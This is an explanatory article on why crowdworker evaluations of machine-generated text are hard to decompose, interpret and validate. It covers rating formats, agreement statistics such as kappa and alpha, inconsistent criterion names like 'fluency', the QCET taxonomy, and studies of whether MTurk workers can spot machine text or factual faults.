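# Why crowdworker evaluations of generated text are hard to decompose, interpret and validate

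## What is a crowdworker evaluation, and what would it take to understand its score?

In a crowdworker evaluation, researchers pay members of the public, by the task or by the hour, to judge machine-written text. They recruit these workers through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, and usually never learn who they are. The workers read summaries, translations, stories or chatbot replies, and rate each text, pick the better of two, or point out mistakes. The researchers then turn the judgments into a score for each system. Most such studies come from natural language generation (NLG), the branch of computer science concerned with software that writes.

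Crowds took over much of this work from experts because they were cheap, quick and available in large numbers. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid two dollars for 7,000 MTurk labels of the emotions in news headlines. On average, the pooled labels of four non-experts matched expert opinion as well as one expert's labels did. Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, then tried the approach on generated text, in this case machine translations. For $9.75, MTurk workers repeated a set of rankings that translation researchers had made. A single worker agreed with the experts on 41% of comparisons, compared with a third expected by chance. Five workers together reached 53%, and the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. The busiest worker did barely better than chance, apparently because they clicked at random.

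The scores matter because human judgments are used to rank systems and to train them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave automatic scores for the entries to WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, with a notice that the human ranking would be more reliable and would replace them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce text that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains on the pairs themselves. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, adapts DPO to translation by replacing the human choices with those of an automatic quality estimator. Such estimators have generally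 been trained on earlier human ratings, so people still influence the result indirectly.

Human ratings are also the standard for checking automatic measures. WMT (2026), for example, ranks those measures by how closely their output correlates with human scores. LLM judges, which are language models that rate text in place of people, are checked against human ratings too. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges appeared in more papers than human evaluation did in 2025. A mistake about what people's ratings mean can therefore also affect conclusions about automatic measures and LLM judges.

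### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team has two systems, A and B, that summarise news articles, and wants to know which is better. Every step in this example has a counterpart in real studies.

A crowdworker evaluation begins with choosing items, the texts that a rater will judge one at a time. If two systems each summarise the same 100 articles, the evaluation has 200 items, which is an ordinary size. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 and found a median of 170 items and three raters. None of the research teams had calculated beforehand how many items they needed.

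Then the team writes instructions. It can ask for an overall rating, which is a single mark for general quality, or for ratings on one or more criteria, which are specific qualities such as fluency. It should also explain what the marks mean. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) describes every point on its fluency scale, from 1 for largely unintelligible text to 5 for text that reads like the work of a proficient native speaker. But a text in the wrong language also gets a 1, however well it reads. Only around half of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample include any guidelines for raters. The invented team writes one line, asking raters to score the overall quality of each summary from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

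Researchers next recruit and screen workers. Platforms record how often past clients accepted a worker's output, and researchers commonly set a minimum rate. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) required an approval rate above 98%, more than 1,000 approved tasks, residence in an English-speaking country and Amazon's "Masters" status. A trial of the actual task is a better filter, since a high approval rate shows only that other clients accepted the worker's output on other tasks. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) needed workers to find factual errors and admitted only those who had first found at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. It paid them roughly $20 an hour.

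With three raters per summary, the team collects 600 ratings. It has to decide which rater sees which summaries. If assignment is purely random, a pessimistic rater may happen to see one system more often than another, as Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) note in *Pearmut*, which presents a tool for running translation evaluations. The team also needs a way to catch raters who are not reading. *SWI* (2025) included a text deliberately made less coherent, and used the answers on it and completion times to decide whose work to reject. That study had three raters for every batch of six items, paid $10 an hour and cost about $120 in all.

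A pilot may change the task. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) first asked ten Prolific participants to rank chatbot replies by empathy, found that keeping a consistent order over 24 items tired them and led to contradictions, and switched to a 5-point rating. The researchers kept 116 of the 151 people who then took part, dropping anyone whose ratings both hardly varied and lay far from a reference answer. This rule removes people who click the same button throughout, but it would also remove someone who honestly found the replies similar.

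Finally, the team averages the ratings, gets 4.1 for system A and 3.8 for system B, and announces that A has won. Averaging gives every step on the scale equal weight, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5. On the fluency scale above, the step from 1 to 2 separates gibberish from text whose meaning is mostly recoverable, while the step from 4 to 5 removes slight awkwardness. A careful team would also run a statistical test to see how easily chance in the selection of articles and raters could have produced a gap of 0.3. Only 9% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report any such statistics.

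### What each format records

The invented team used a scale, on which a rater scores one text at a time, usually from 1 to 5. Translation researchers also use a range from 0 to 100, which they call Direct Assessment. The researcher gets a number for each question on the form but doesn't learn how the rater arrived at it. Scales are common but not universal. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 22% of papers used Likert scales (a short row of ordered answers), 21% numeric scales, 22% pairwise comparison and 26% a choice between two answers, such as yes or no.

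In a pairwise preference, the rater reads two texts and picks the better one. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) reports that raters sometimes agree more in this format. But it doesn't measure absolute quality, since A may beat B every time while both are poor. One choice can also cover several qualities at once. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) had nine raters choose between 35-word excerpts on fluency, naturalness and coherence together, and converted 300 of these choices into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by whom they beat. When one excerpt was smoother and the other made more sense, the rater had to weigh the two qualities, and the choice didn't show how they did it.

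Error marking keeps more of the rater's reasoning. Raters highlight each faulty stretch of text and grade it as minor or major. Raters using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics protocol also name the type of each error, while those using Error Span Annotation leave out the type and add a score from 0 to 100. WMT's 2026 human evaluation used Error Span Annotation, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in it across 102,060 items, none with a type. Readers therefore can't tell from the marks alone whether a system lost points for getting the meaning wrong or for clumsy phrasing.

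People also differ over where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human marking on the same translations and found an overlap of at most 0.51 on the F1 measure, where 1 would mean identical markings. Marking errors in detail is also expensive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reports that a detailed check for factual errors took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text, so checking 200 such texts would cost about $6,000.

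### What it would mean to understand 4.1 against 3.8

A reader who wants to understand the hypothetical result can ask the team to decompose, interpret or validate it, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Decomposing the score means identifying which qualities produced the gap. Each system received 300 ratings, so a gap of 0.3 amounts to 90 points. B might be a little clumsy and lose one point from each of its three raters on 30 summaries. Or it might write as well as A but invent a serious falsehood in ten summaries, and lose three points from each rater on each of those. Both cases cost B 90 points and give the same average, but they need quite different fixes. A cluster of very low ratings might hint at the second case, but it wouldn't show what was wrong with the summaries.

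Asking about fluency and accuracy separately could show where B falls behind, but this assumes that overall quality is made up of parts, which researchers dispute. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reports that some researchers measure overall quality directly, because raters seem to find the criteria hard to tell apart, while others would rate each criterion and weight it by importance. The paper adds that, past a certain level, more fluency may not help a text convey its message. If so, the weights depend on the texts, and no fixed formula can divide the 0.3 between fluency and accuracy.

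Interpreting a score means saying what can be concluded from it, and for which readers and uses. It may be fairly safe to conclude that these raters preferred system A's summaries of these articles. It is less safe to conclude that a newspaper should use A, because that also depends on editors, other articles and a purpose the raters did not have. Celikyilmaz and colleagues warn that paid raters may want different things from a system than its users would. They also cite a project that generated personalised letters to help smokers quit, in which the researchers counted how many recipients quit. Raters could judge such a letter to be excellent even if it helped nobody quit. Such tests are slow and expensive, and van der Lee and colleagues found them in only three of the 89 papers they surveyed from two 2018 conferences.

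Validating the score means giving evidence for the interpretation. If the team says A is more accurate, it could insert false statements into some summaries and see whether the ratings fall, or have specialists check every summary against its article. Evidence that the ratings track accuracy would do little to support the claim that A suits a newspaper, so the team has to decide what it is claiming before it can look for evidence.

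### Agreement, reliability and validity

Four terms from measurement theory help here. The construct is the property the researcher wants to measure, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article. The criterion is the quality named on the rating form, such as "accuracy", which raters may interpret differently from the researcher. Reliability is how far the same procedure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning people give the score. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) describes construct validity as whether evaluation tasks and datasets measure the intended capabilities.

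Researchers usually report on reliability by way of agreement between raters. The simplest figure is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer, but two people who answered at random would agree some of the time as well. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Suppose two raters each mark 100 summaries as accurate or inaccurate, with these results:

| | Rater 2: accurate | Rater 2: inaccurate |
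|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: accurate | 70 | 10 |
| Rater 1: inaccurate | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 summaries, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater answered "accurate" 80% of the time. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have said "accurate" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the summaries and "inaccurate" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the standard coefficient for two raters, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both raters had used the two answers equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

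Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Few of the papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed reported an agreement coefficient, and those coefficients were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) reports a much lower alpha of 0.139 for MTurk workers in the United States who had approval rates of at least 98% and at least 5,000 approved tasks. The study hired trained graduate students instead.

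A high coefficient would not have shown that the ratings were right. Suppose two raters must mark each of ten summaries as accurate or inaccurate. They see the summaries but not the articles, so both judge by how well each summary reads. They pass the five polished summaries and fail the five clumsy ones, agreeing every time, for a kappa of 1. They would give the same ratings a week later. But three of the polished summaries and two of the clumsy ones contain a false statement, so the raters judged four of the ten correctly. The team would have published these ratings as a measure of accuracy, when what they reliably measured was polish.

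A milder case occurred in practice when Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used a two-stage process to select MTurk workers for judging summaries. The selected workers agreed strongly with one another, but on a subset of the data their judgments matched those of experts less well than the researchers had expected. The researchers concluded that the workers needed more training in judging correctness. Experts make mistakes too, so the mismatch does not prove that the workers were wrong, but the researchers could not have found it from the workers' agreement alone.

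## Do evaluations that use the same word rate the same thing?

Evaluations that use the same word often rate different things. Two teams can each publish a "fluency" score after asking their raters quite different questions, so anyone who compares the scores is comparing two different qualities. The mismatch is hard to spot because many researchers publish a criterion's name without its definition or the question that raters answered.

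### Counting names and meanings

To measure the problem, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues went through the 578 papers that the two main NLG meetings published from 2000 to 2019 for *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020). They kept the 165 that included a human evaluation, whether by crowdworkers, experts or users. Nine of the researchers then recorded 16 details of each evaluation, including the name of the criterion, its definition and the question put to raters. Even in the final round, with detailed guidelines, recording these details took them 25 to 30 minutes per paper.

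The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion. They did not define the criterion for 279 of these, did not give the question asked for 311, and did not name the criterion for 98.

Across the papers the coders found 204 different names. To see how many qualities lay behind them, they grouped the evaluations by what raters seemed to have judged. They went by the definition and the question where a paper gave them, and by their own best guess where it didn't. This produced 71 groups, so about two thirds of the names were duplicates. But single names also covered several qualities, and "fluency" was the worst case:

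| Name used in the papers | Different meanings |
|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 |
| Readability | 10 |
| Coherence | 8 |
| Naturalness | 6 |
| Accuracy | 4 |
| Clarity | 4 |

A meaning here is one of the 71 criteria or a combination of them. (The published list for fluency includes one combination twice, so 14 may be the better figure.)

These totals depend on the coders' judgment, and the coders often disagreed. When they tested themselves on a separate set of papers, their agreement on the criterion was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 to 0.25 depending on which coders they compared. They revised the guidelines once more before the final coding, but the exact figures of 71 and 15 still deserve some caution. The disagreement also supports their main point, because other readers are unlikely to work out what a paper's raters judged if nine specialists with the whole paper in front of them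 can't agree on it.

### One word, several questions

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three 2020 papers that all report fluency. Yu and colleagues give little more than the phrase "judging the question fluency". Van de Cruys defines fluent text as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". For Pan and colleagues, fluent text "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

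A rater who follows Van de Cruys's definition of fluency should give the sentence "My brother is taller than the square root of Tuesday" full marks, while one who follows Pan's should mark it down. Raters given only Yu's phrase would have to decide for themselves. A system that wrote grammatical nonsense could therefore be rated very fluent in one paper and not at all fluent in another.

Pan's definition also makes the score harder to decompose, since a low rating could reflect bad grammar or bad logic. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that combined at least two criteria, and some combined four. Different words can also refer to the same criterion. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, a 2021 survey, cites one team that defined "fluent" as grammatically correct and another that defined "readability" the same way.

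Some of this confusion begins with the people who design the evaluations. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or study text generators and surveyed 61. One interviewee had learned from linguists that fluency and grammaticality are clearly distinct, but thought most people in the field didn't know this. When asked which qualities mattered, others named automatic metrics such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A team that equates quality with perplexity can't check whether perplexity is a good measure of quality.

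Even so, 56% of those surveyed agreed that crowdsourced evaluation is reliable, and 44% put fluency among the most important criteria. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and most were researchers too, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field.

### A standard set of criteria

Belz and colleagues propose a common list of criteria, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET), to which researchers can match their own. It grew out of the 71 groups from the 2020 survey. To identify a criterion, they ask what would make one system better than another in a given evaluation. In one study they discuss, eight people booked flights by talking to a computer. In another, 200 people ran searches with two algorithms. Both teams timed the participants, so both evaluations belong under "task completion speed", where the better system is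 the one that lets people finish sooner.

Three questions then determine where a criterion goes:

1. What do raters need besides the text? For fluency, they need nothing else. To judge whether a summary is faithful they need the article, which was the system's input. Other criteria require a model answer, or something outside the system, such as a user with a task to finish.
2. What type of quality is it? Correctness covers errors that raters can count, such as misspellings, so a perfect text has none. Goodness has no such ceiling, since a text without a single awkward phrase might still flow better. Features are properties that are desirable only in some settings. Simple language, for example, suits a text for beginners but not every story.
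3. Does the criterion concern the form of the text, its content, or both together?

Belz and colleagues classify the "naturalness" criterion that Novikova and colleagues (2018) used to evaluate short texts generated from data. Raters were asked whether a native speaker could have produced the text. They could see the data and a rival text, but the question mentioned neither, so the criterion concerns the text alone. Its type is goodness, because sounding more native is always better and no list of errors defines a perfectly native-sounding text. It covers both form and content. These properties place the criterion under "humanlikeness" and, one level down, "native speaker likeness".

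QCET reserves the name "naturalness" for a different quality, which is whether a remark suits its setting. For example, the question "Is your bank account overdrawn?" is good English, but it would be odd in the middle of a recipe.

The second example is Kamath and colleagues' (2024) evaluation of highlights from long descriptions of holiday accommodation. Suppose a developer wants highlights with fewer mistakes. Raters need the input, because they have to compare the highlights with the original description. They can count the mistakes, so this is a matter of correctness, and the mistakes are in the meaning, so the aspect is content. This part of the taxonomy includes "absence of omissions", "absence of additions" and "consistency with input". Omissions should not count as mistakes here, because highlights are supposed to leave things out. Kamath and colleagues assessed the other two criteria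 under different names.

The same steps would help the invented team from the previous section, which wanted to know whether its news summaries were accurate. If an article gives a wrong date and the summary repeats it, the summary is consistent with its input but still false. Raters can catch the error only by checking an outside source. If the rating form lists only "accuracy", they have to guess whether the team wants summaries that match the article or summaries that are true.

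QCET describes what researchers already measure. In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) drew its 114 criteria from 933 evaluations and kept the most common name for each where they could. They think a list of what researchers ought to measure would be very hard to justify objectively.

However, the categories are not always clear-cut. The same paper presents coherence as a property of form and content together, then a few lines later lists it under content alone. QCET's definition of fluency is circular, because it defines a better system as one that produces more fluent output. Belz and colleagues did this deliberately to avoid words like "grammatical". Their notes add that fluent text flows well and doesn't make the reader stop, but a researcher who copied only the definition would give raters no more help than Yu's phrase does.

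Researchers have been slow to adopt the list. In *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues observed that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions four years after the survey. They built an interactive version because the original list was unwieldy and hard to learn.

Yang and colleagues have since used language models to sort the criteria from 3,334 papers into an extended version of QCET. Two people checked a sample of 155 and gave the matches average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But the models were given only the name of each criterion, as the researchers acknowledge, so all three of the 2020 definitions above would presumably count as fluency. Yang and colleagues report that fluency has become a less common criterion in research on summaries and dialogue, but their results show only that researchers use the label less often. Some of those who stopped using it may never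 have measured fluency in QCET's sense.

### A form for recording what raters did

Standard names are of limited use if researchers don't report the rest of the procedure, and missing details make studies hard to repeat. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, offer a form called HEDS for reporting these details. Researchers complete one sheet per experiment, and can do so in advance as a public plan. The sheet covers the systems, the choice of texts, the raters, the criteria and the ethics of the study. Researchers record how many raters there were, whether they were experts, how they were recruited and what training they had. They also answer QCET's three questions about each criterion.

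All this takes time. A later version has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each criterion, so an evaluation with four criteria requires 97 answers.

Some researchers do fill in the sheet. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which presents a set of paired Quebec French sentences, includes a completed sheet that classifies its criterion as one of form, judged on the text alone. Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum*, published a completed sheet for their repeat of an earlier fluency study. These two examples don't show that the practice is common, and Belz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers usually report very little beyond the name of the criterion.

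### Raters have to understand the task

Raters need to know what to judge before they start, so a definition that appears only in the published paper helps readers but not raters. In *Human eval*, Reiter argues that if a task is fuzzy or complicated and the instructions are thin, raters will each interpret it in their own way. The results will then be hard to replicate and may not mean anything. Reiter, who has long worked on text generation, wrote this after a 2024 workshop where teams described their attempts to repeat earlier evaluations.

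In one of Reiter's examples, van Miltenburg and colleagues repeated a study by August and colleagues (2022), whose systems wrote definitions of scientific terms. Raters answered the question "How fluent is this definition?" on a four-point scale. They were given a few examples of fluent and disfluent text but no explanation of "fluent". One system defined "etchplain" as "See etchplain." One rater considered this cheating and marked it down, while others saw nothing wrong with its fluency. None of the examples covered such a case.

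All ten raters worked in language technology, so inexperience doesn't explain the split. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. The rater who agreed least with the others had accidentally scored three batches twice, and those two sets of scores correlated at 0.85. This rater apparently had a consistent idea of fluency that the others didn't share, and wasn't careless. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated the same study separately in *ReproHum #0033-3*, and their raters' comments also suggested that the concept was ambiguous.

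Still, the three systems in van Miltenburg's repeat ranked in the same order as in the original, probably because the differences between them were large. A loosely defined criterion may be enough to rank systems that are far apart, but a developer can't use it to learn what the best one does better.

Criteria that look countable can also be ambiguous. Reiter describes a study in which raters counted redundancies, and one text mentioned a pub's "low price range" twice. It was unclear whether to count this as one redundancy, two or three.

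A better definition does not always solve the problem. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) tried a different definition of fluency when repeating another study, but according to Reiter it did not help much. Reiter recommends a pilot to check whether workers understand the task, especially if the researchers will never deal with them again.

### The case against detailed definitions

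Detailed definitions take time and money. Reiter mentions a team whose experts worked out together what they were measuring before they rated anything, and concedes that this takes more of both than sending tasks to crowdworkers. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 37% of respondents already ranked the cost of crowdsourcing among the three biggest limits on their evaluations.

A strict definition of a criterion also narrows what raters can respond to. Researchers could settle the etchplain dispute by telling raters to ignore whether a word's definition is useful. Agreement would probably rise, but the score would no longer reflect a fault that matters to anyone who looks the word up.

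The definition may also impose the researcher's idea of quality on readers who don't share it. Just over half of the people Zhou and colleagues surveyed thought that generated text should follow the standard grammar of its language. If "fluent" means obeying the rules of mainstream US English, evaluators will give lower ratings to text in Appalachian English or African American Language, even when speakers of those varieties find it fluent.

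These objections are strongest when the evaluation measures the reader's own reaction. A team that wants to know which summaries people like can ask one broad question, as long as it reports the answer as a preference. Where raters genuinely disagree, Reiter suggests recording the spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. The objections are much weaker when the team wants to claim that system A is more accurate. A rater who takes "accurate" to mean "confident in tone" has answered a different question, and the team should have ruled out that reading.

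Workers may not apply a definition even when it is clear. They may skim it, forget it after fifty items or confuse it with another criterion on the same form. Things outside the definition can also affect their ratings. Belz and colleagues classify an evaluation by the question raters answered, but they note that the data and the rival text on the screen may have influenced Novikova's raters. A team can use QCET to decide what to ask, but it has to test its workers to learn whether they judge what it asked about.

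## Can crowdworkers see the faults they are asked to judge?

Crowdworkers see some faults and regularly miss others, even when the question is clear. They tend to do worst when finding a fault requires reading slowly or checking the source. In a 2009 study by Callison-Burch, crowdworkers ranked translations nearly as well as experts. Language models have since become more fluent, so more of the remaining faults are in the content. Two studies from 2021 tested whether the usual crowd methods still worked.

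### Telling GPT-3 from a person

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked MTurk workers to guess whether a person or a machine had written a text. The machine texts came from OpenAI's GPT-2 and its more capable successor, GPT-3. Each worker read five texts of a single type (stories, local news articles or recipes), each little more than 100 words long. They rated each text on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their answers. The study had 780 participants, 130 for each combination of model and text type. As is customary, workers had to live in the US, have completed more than 1,000 tasks and have an approval rate above 95%.

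Workers who had to tell GPT-2's texts from human writing were right 57.9% of the time. Those who judged GPT-3's texts were right 49.9% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing, and they labeled about two thirds of the texts as human-written. Both groups chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time, so workers were no less confident with GPT-3, even though they did no better than chance.

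The researchers then sorted the reasons in 150 of the answers about GPT-3. Of these reasons, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar or style, and only 25% concerned content. The rest were about what machines can or can't do. One worker wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer", which was no longer true of GPT-3. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Spelling mistakes, for example, convinced some that a person had written the text and others that a machine had.

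Clark and colleagues tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new workers:

- Written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text from the same prompt. Accuracy was 53%.

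Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant overall gain in accuracy, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice did lead workers to pay more attention to content. Half of their reasons now concerned it, up from a quarter, but this made them only slightly more accurate.

These workers couldn't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but we can't conclude that they overlooked faults, because the study didn't establish which texts had any. If a machine writes a recipe as well as a person does, even a perfect judge of recipes may be unable to tell which of them wrote it.

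### The same stories, read by workers and by teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, came closer to testing judgments of quality. They took 200 story openings that people had posted on Reddit in response to a prompt, and had a version of GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. MTurk workers and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Many of the machine's stories soon wandered away from the prompt, so the researchers expected them to score clearly lower. These are the average scores:

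| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories alone (three runs) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
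| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories, they scored the two almost the same, and the result of the comparison depended on the day. The researchers had the human stories rated three times, with the same filters but new workers each time. Average likability was 3.37 on the first day and 3.73 on the second. GPT-2's average was slightly higher than the first of these and lower than the second.

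Workers who rated a human story and a GPT-2 story together gave the GPT-2 story much lower marks for relevance, so they could evidently see that GPT-2's stories strayed from the prompt. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that workers who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously. If so, part of the problem was how workers used the rating scale, and having a human story for comparison helped.

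The teachers found a large gap between the human and GPT-2 stories without seeing them side by side. They rated the GPT-2 stories a week after the human ones and didn't know that a machine had written them. By then they also had plenty of practice. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two.

Many workers also read too fast. One worker's median time between submissions was 13 seconds, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed. Amazon's records showed an average of six minutes per story for this worker, apparently because the worker had accepted several tasks at once. When the researchers removed everyone whose median was under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average.

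The teachers also agreed little about coherence. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, about the same as in the best run with workers. When two of the teachers later re-rated the stories on which they had disagreed most, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating in about a fifth of cases. The teachers' average ratings still distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, as did those of three more teachers whom the researchers hired online. Nobody could have told from the agreement on coherence alone which group's scores were more informative. The teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 for 200 stories against $144 for the workers.

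### What frequent users of chatbots notice

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, repeated the guessing task with newer models and longer texts. They collected 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by models such as GPT-4o. They paid freelancers $2 per article to guess whether a person or a model wrote it and to explain their answer in a paragraph.

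Four of the freelancers either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. On the first 60 articles, they correctly identified 57% of the machine-written ones but also labelled about 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth freelancer, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost always right. The researchers found four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. The majority vote of the five experienced people was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine-written articles and had told a model to disguise others.

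The inexperienced and experienced readers saw the same 60 articles for the same pay, and all had to explain their answers, so carelessness probably doesn't account for the gap. Nobody trained the experienced readers or told them when they were wrong. They seem to have learned to recognize generated text by working with it regularly for months, a skill Clark and colleagues couldn't teach with three examples.

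However, five people are a very small sample, and the majority vote hides the fact that one of them caught none of the disguised articles. That person missed them because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Experience with one model's habits may not carry over to the next model.

People without this experience apparently still do worse. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not distinguish machine-written news from human news. Those who said they knew more about fake news did somewhat better. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, which left very little human writing for comparison.

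The frequent users also paid a lot of attention to form. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than anything else. Clark's workers therefore had trouble partly because many of them had the wrong idea of machine style, not just because they looked at style. They expected bad grammar from a machine, while Russell's experienced readers knew that small mistakes were more typical of people.

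That clue shows why detecting the author is a different task from judging quality. A grammatical mistake should lower a text's rating for grammar, but it should also make a reader more likely to think a person wrote it. Similarly, someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles, and one of the frequent users had learned to notice such names. Mentioning an Emily doesn't make an article worse unless the model made her up, which a reader can't tell from the name alone.

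Skill at detecting generated text is also weak evidence that a reader would catch a wrong date. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because their readers rarely seemed to rely on it.

### Screening and attention checks

If some crowdworkers are much better judges than others, approval rates are of little use for finding them, because clients seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of MTurk workers have a rate of 98% or more. They required a rate of 99% and at least 10,000 approved tasks, and still had to discard 35% of the ratings because they were made too fast.

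Zhang and colleagues tested 200 workers on the task itself. The workers studied examples, then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary could be found in the article. The test included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers. Although all the workers had approval rates of at least 99%, 31% failed this check. Only 26 workers made no more than one mistake on the whole test when scored against the researchers' own answers. Twelve of them then completed ten more batches of four summaries. Finding these twelve cost $514, or about $43 each.

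Eight of the twelve finished the final task, in which they scored how much information a summary shared with a model summary. Their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, against 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers. On a sample of 50 questions, their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with those of experts. The sample was too small to settle the matter, since the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.61 and 0.65. The experts' answers don't seem to have been arbitrary, because GPT-4's scores correlated with them at 0.83.

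During the ten batches, the best-matched pair of selected workers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, while no pair of experts got above 0.27. But at least one worker passed every stage of the screening, including the attention check, despite usually submitting answers in less time than most people would need to read the article.

Zhang's attention checks tested whether workers had read the instructions. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, instead planted faults in some of the texts. Their workers compared short hotel highlights with the full descriptions and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Each worker did eight real examples and two with a conspicuous planted error, such as a highlight that promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

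Only 24% of the 124 workers passed both checks. The researchers had taken the usual precautions of recruiting native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, running three pilots and offering a bonus for passing. An earlier study of similar highlights asked 30 people per item only whether there was an error and, if so, what kind. Between 19 and 22 of each 30 passed its single check. The simpler task may have helped, but one check is also easier to pass than two.

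Spotting a planted fault is closer to the real job than following an instruction to click a certain button. But a worker who notices that a text puts the Hudson in Dubai may still miss a subtler error. Checking workers' written explanations has also become a weaker safeguard. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 people for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers, but workers can now have a chatbot write a plausible one. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote roughly 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys after ChatGPT appeared.

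### When is a rater who differs from experts wrong?

Most of these studies treat experts as the standard. Workers who disagree with the experts can most safely be called wrong when other people can check the answer themselves. In the hotel study, in-house experts reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. If a highlight mentions a pool and the description does too, anyone can find the sentence and confirm that a worker who marked the pool as an error was wrong. Whether a true detail is misleading is more a matter of opinion, so disagreeing with the experts about that is weaker evidence of a mistake.

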